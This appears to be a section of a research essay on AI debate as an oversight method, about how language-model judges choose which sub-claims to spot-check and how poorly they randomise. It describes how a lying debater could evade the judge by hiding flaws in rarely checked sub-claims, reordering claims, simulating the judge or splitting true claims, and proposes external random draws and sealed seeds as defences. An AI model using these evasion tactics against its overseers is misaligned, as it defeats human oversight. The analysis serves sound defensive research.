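An even draw is best only if every false sub-claim is worth the same to the liar. Suppose the judge checks one of two sub-claims, and an undetected flaw earns three points in the first and two in the second. If the judge is equally likely to check either, the liar does best by putting the flaw in the first, which earns 1.5 points on average. If the judge checks the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, the liar averages 1.2 points with either choice. The judge can announce these percentages in advance, as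 long as nobody can foresee the draw itself.

### How evenly models and people choose

Language models can be bad at choosing randomly, even though they write by drawing one word or part of a word at a time from a list of probabilities. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random number from 1 to 10, and it answered 7 97% of the time. If such a judge picked among ten sub-claims, the liar would only have to keep the seventh one true. The other nine share the remaining 3%, so at least one of them has no more than a 1 in 300 chance of being picked.

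When asked for a number from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. It called heads in 85% of coin flips.

Training a model to follow instructions makes the problem worse. When Jang and colleagues asked models to choose evenly among five numbers, the statistical distance from an even distribution was 0.11 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.45 for the instruction-tuned version. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B it was 0.80, which is the distance for a model that always gives the same number.

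Raising the temperature setting, which makes less likely words more likely, does little to fix this. On some tasks, GPT-4o gave one answer such a high probability that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the highest available setting is 2. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told models to answer "1" with probability 49% and "0" otherwise, but the models answered "0" almost every time. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum temperature made essentially no difference. In *B-score* (2025), GPT-4o still chose 7 far more than 10% of the time at a temperature of 1.5.

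Rewording the request has not solved the problem either. Jang and colleagues tried seven changes to the prompt, including step-by-step instructions for drawing a number, and the average distance from the requested probabilities fell only from 0.52 to 0.43 at best. The language of the prompt can matter more. For *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) made 75,600 requests to six models in seven languages. Asked for a number from 1 to 10 at the highest temperature, Gemini 2.0 chose 7 in every English reply but in only 34% of Japanese ones. Only one of the six models ever chose 1 or 10, and it did so rarely. A debater could therefore usually hide a flaw in the first or last of ten sub-claims without the judge checking it.

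In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) found the same weakness in six newer models. Foster told each model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. When the stated probability was 10%, five of the six never chose the first letter if they had to reason without a random number generator. A judge with this weakness, told to spot-check one debate in ten, would probably never check any.

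Foster also had the models play a game with two options, in which one player wins more by matching the other's choice and the opponent wins more by avoiding a match. A judge looking for a flaw is in a similar position to the matching player. Foster raised this player's prize for a match on one option and left the opponent's prizes unchanged. The matching player should still choose each option half the time, because otherwise the opponent knows which one to avoid. But at the highest prize, the models chose the option with the larger prize in 95 to 99.7% of replies. Some worked out the right mix but then picked a single option because they had to give one answer. A judge who cares most about errors in one sub-claim might likewise check it every time, which would leave the liar free to put errors in the others.

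The table gives Foster's results with and without a generator. The opponent learned from half of the model's choices and then played against the other half. Its gain is how much more it earned than under perfect play.

| Model | Chose a 10% option, no generator | Chose a 10% option, with generator | Opponent's gain, no generator | Opponent's gain, with generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 10.0% | 25.8% | None detectable |
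| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 11.7% | 23.6% | None detectable |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 7.5% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0% | 9.0% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 10.2% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 2.1% | 10.6% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

All six models followed stated probabilities closely when they had a generator. In the game, though, they had to decide whether to use it. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the two options had equal prizes, but in only 7% when one prize was higher.

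The order of the options matters too. When the prizes gave the matching player no reason to prefer either option and there was no generator, Gemma 4 chose the one listed first in all 1,440 replies. Claude Haiku, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini each did so in at least 348 of 360 replies. A debater who decides the order of its sub-claims could therefore influence which one such a judge checks.

Showing a model its earlier choices can make the totals look right while making the next choice easier to predict, which an auditor who only counted the choices would miss. *B-score* found that showing GPT-4o its history reduced its bias more than raising the temperature did, because the model switched to other numbers after the history showed repeated 7s. When Foster asked for an even split and showed the models their earlier choices, five of the six switched options in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions. All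 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent draws would produce that result about a quarter of the time.

People have similar habits, and *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) notes that they struggle to produce random sequences. Coronado-Blázquez describes an informal poll in which about 200,000 people chose a number from 1 to 100. They favoured numbers containing a 7 and avoided multiples of ten. When asked which number others would choose least, they named 37 and 73, both of which were popular. Foster reports that 96% of people in an earlier laboratory version of the matching game chose the option with the large prize. Professional tennis players and penalty takers come closer to the right mix, but they practise against opponents who exploit predictable choices.

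### Predicting the judge

A debater that can run a copy of the judge doesn't need a list of the judge's favourites. Foster measured how often two copies of the same model made the same choice when given the same prompt. Without a generator, copies in the matching role agreed at least 83% of the time in every version of the game, except for Gemini at a middling prize (57%). Two independent 50/50 choices would agree half the time. With a generator, agreement between copies of the same model fell to about 50% for Claude Haiku, GPT-6 Luna and Nemotron.

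Suppose a copy of the judge correctly predicts, 83% of the time, which of ten sub-claims the judge will check. If the judge's most likely choice is always the same sub-claim, the other nine share the remaining 17%, so a lying debater can find one with a less than 2% chance of being checked. To make this prediction, the debater needs the judge's exact prompt. It already has most of that prompt if the judge reads the debate and follows published instructions.

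Asking a model what it would do predicts its behaviour much less well than running it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. When the models saw the exact questions, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.24. When they instead saw a record of their own past behaviour, it was 0.19, while a different model reading the same record reached 0.28. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) likewise found that models had no consistent advantage in explaining their own behaviour, and general ability seemed to matter at least as much.

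An earlier study, *Looking Inward* (2024), did find that models trained to predict their own behavior did so more accurately than other models trained on the same examples. The disagreement may come from differences in the tasks or the training. Either way, a debater can learn to predict a judge by studying its record, even if the judge has different weights.

That record can be short. If the liar watches 50 checks by the judge who checks one sub-claim 1% of the time and each of the other nine 11% of the time, any particular one of the nine will have been checked with probability 99.7%, but there is a 61% chance that the rare one never has. A liar who picks a sub-claim that has not been checked will therefore usually find the rare one. In training, the debater doesn't need to see the record, since the solver in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned its judge's weaknesses from the rewards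 alone.

A debater with access to the judge could also measure directly which numbers the judge favours. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measures a model's preferences by asking it for a random number in many wordings and combining the probabilities it gives each answer. The paper uses the results to correct the scores that model judges award.

These studies show that "random" choices by current models are often easy to predict. None of them had a debater predict which sub-claim a judge would check, so they don't show how much a trained debater would gain from doing so.

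### Drunk drivers and fish sellers

Police and market inspectors face the same problem as the judge, and economists have tested how predictable inspections should be. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) describes work with the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan on checkpoints for drunk drivers. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, reports in its summary, *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, that the programme covered 123 police stations chosen at random from 183 in 11 districts. Some stations kept the checkpoint at the best location, and others rotated it among three. The researchers also varied the intensity of the crackdown at random.

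Banerjee and colleagues found that moving the checkpoint around cut accidents at night by 17% and deaths at night by 25%. Keeping it in one place made no significant difference. The period covers the two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it, according to the trial's registry entry (Banerjee 2017).

This fits the calculation. With three roads and one fixed checkpoint, the probability of a check is 1 on one road and 0 on the other two, so a driver who knows where it is can always avoid it. Random rotation makes the probability one third on each road. However, rotation also brings police to more roads, which could reduce accidents even if drivers knew the timetable. A third group of stations that rotated on a published timetable would have separated the effect of covering more roads from the effect of being unpredictable.

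The size of the effect is also uncertain. CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a summary from a crime policy research centre, reports declines of 29 to 30% for the rotating checkpoints. It adds that two or three checks a week worked better than one, and that daytime accidents may have risen in the areas with rotation, which suggests some drunk driving shifted to daytime.

Banerjee and colleagues also used their data to estimate how drivers learn and respond. Their estimates imply that the police should carry out half of the checks on roads that had less drunk driving before the crackdown, because drivers move to those roads. But in an early draft, they noted that a predictable police presence at the worst spot may work in a short campaign, before offenders understand what the police are doing.

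In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) ran a randomised trial with vendors in Chile who were selling fish illegally. They varied how often inspectors visited and whether the visits followed a predictable schedule. Mystery shoppers posing as customers visited the vendors every day to check whether the illegal sales had stopped. Unpredictable inspections reduced illegal sales more than predictable ones.

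Frequent inspections, which should have kept vendors from moving their sales to other days and markets, backfired because vendors learned faster how to cheat. They hid their sales and found other ways to avoid fines. In a later version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) report that these defences spread over time, as their model of learning predicted. An information campaign for consumers achieved two thirds of the gain from the best inspection scheme, and the government chose to expand the campaign instead.

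More frequent checks helped in India, where police breath-tested drivers, and hurt in Chile, where inspectors visited fish sellers. One possible reason is that a breath test is hard to fool, so a tested driver learns only where the police were, whereas a fish seller also learns what inspectors look for. An unpredictable schedule hides the time and place of the next check but not what the inspector will look for.

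The percentages from these trials don't apply to trained models. Drivers had a few weeks to learn, while a debater may go through millions of judged debates before anyone relies on it, so the advantage of a short surprise campaign would disappear unless the check was missing from training. Drivers could stay sober or travel by day, but a debater defending a false answer has to put the flaw somewhere. A driver may also fear a fine without ever having met a checkpoint, whereas training changes a debater mainly through the rewards it receives, so a penalty too rare to occur in training would have little effect.

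### Moving the draw outside the judge

The simplest remedy is to let a computer make the draw. Foster's results suggest that the debate software should do this automatically instead of letting the judge decide when to use a random number generator. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), even strong models stopped randomising when they faced weaker opponents. A judge that underestimates a debater could make the same mistake.

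The judge also shouldn't be able to redraw the random number for a check, because it could keep drawing until it got the check it favored. One draw per check and a rule fixed in advance prevent this. Foster allowed up to four random numbers per decision, though the models rarely asked for more than one.

A judge who wants to check some sub-claims more often than others can write down a probability for each and let a computer make the draw. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was good at writing down probabilities. Its average error was only 0.03 when it described a requested set of probabilities instead of making choices one at a time.

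If no random number generator is available, a prompt may help a model choose randomly. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), the model first writes a random string and then derives its choice from it. The paper reports that this method protected the model against ten strong programs in 100-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, even though the programs saw all earlier moves and the model did not. For a judge, a computer's random number takes less computation and is easier to audit.

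The draw should also come after the debaters have committed themselves, unless the judge needs the result earlier. It still has to be random, because if a judge picks the seventh sub-claim 97% of the time, the liar can foresee that choice however late it is made. For the draw, the organisers could name a public lottery that takes place after the debaters have finished.

If the judge has to use the result during the debate, it can't show the coin straight away. It can still let others audit the draw afterwards:

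1. Before the debate, the judge draws a long random number, called a seed, and publishes a scrambled version of it that nobody can turn back into the seed.
2. The judge uses the seed, under a published rule, to choose what to check or ask.
3. The debaters finish their statements.
4. The judge publishes the seed, and anyone can scramble it again, compare the result with the published version and repeat the draw.

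The scrambled version is a commitment that hides the seed during the debate and prevents the judge from replacing it later. The seed has to be long, because a debater could work out a number from one to ten by scrambling all ten possibilities and comparing the results with the judge's scrambled version.

The seal proves that the judge fixed the seed before reading the arguments, but not that the seed was random. A judge could try several seeds in private and publish the one that leads to its favourite sub-claim. To prevent this, the debaters can add their own numbers, as in doubly-efficient debate, where one honest contributor is enough to make the draw fair. The judge and both debaters must seal their numbers before anyone reveals one. The sum is known only after all three open their seals, so this version works for late coins but not for a judge who needs the result during the debate.

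The last person to open a seal knows the result beforehand and might refuse to open it. The rules should treat a refusal by a debater as a loss. They should also forbid the judge from discarding an unwelcome debate and starting again with a new seed. The judge can make such reruns visible by numbering the debates and publishing all the sealed seeds in advance.

If a judge chooses for itself which sub-claims to check, an auditor can test it by counting how often it checks each one. When the judge picks among ten sub-claims at random with equal probability, the chance that it checks a given one three times or fewer in 100 draws is less than 1%. That chance rises to 98% if the judge checks the sub-claim only 1% of the time. The auditor should also look at the order of the choices, because a judge who takes the sub-claims in turn would pass the count.

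### What the draw cannot supply

Even with a fair draw, someone must decide what counts as one sub-claim. If Alice decides, she can split nine true sub-claims into 999 smaller ones and leave the false one whole. A fair draw then picks the false one once in 1,000 debates instead of once in ten. The judge can limit the number of sub-claims or give less weight to those that hardly affect the conclusion, but then someone has to assess how much each one matters.

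The random draw also can't replace the judge's sense of what looks suspicious. An experienced judge may notice a vague definition or an oddly precise number, and so find honest mistakes far more often than a draw that gives every sub-claim an equal chance. The judge can turn these suspicions into probabilities for the computer's draw. But a debater who has learned what arouses suspicion can word the false sub-claim plainly and make a few true ones look doubtful, and the computer will then rarely check the false one.

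Combining the two methods limits the damage. Suppose a judge's suspicions lead to the flaw 40% of the time with an untrained liar and never with a trained one. If the judge follows its suspicions in half the debates and uses an even draw among ten sub-claims in the other half, it catches the untrained liar 25% of the time and the trained one 5% of the time. The judge should flip a coin to choose the method for each debate after the debaters have finished. Compared with always using an even draw, this halves the chance of catching a trained liar but catches more clumsy lies and honest mistakes.

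The studies of prediction from past behaviour suggest that debaters can learn how a large language model judge behaves, including which claims it is likely to treat as suspect, even though nobody can read its reasoning from its weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list a related open problem: whether debate needs more queries when the judge is too opaque for debaters to exploit its structure.

Finally, the judge has to recognise the flaw when the computer draws the sub-claim that contains it. The Chilean vendors learned to get through inspections they had not foreseen, and a debater can likewise learn to write false sub-claims that pass a check, even when the draw is fair.
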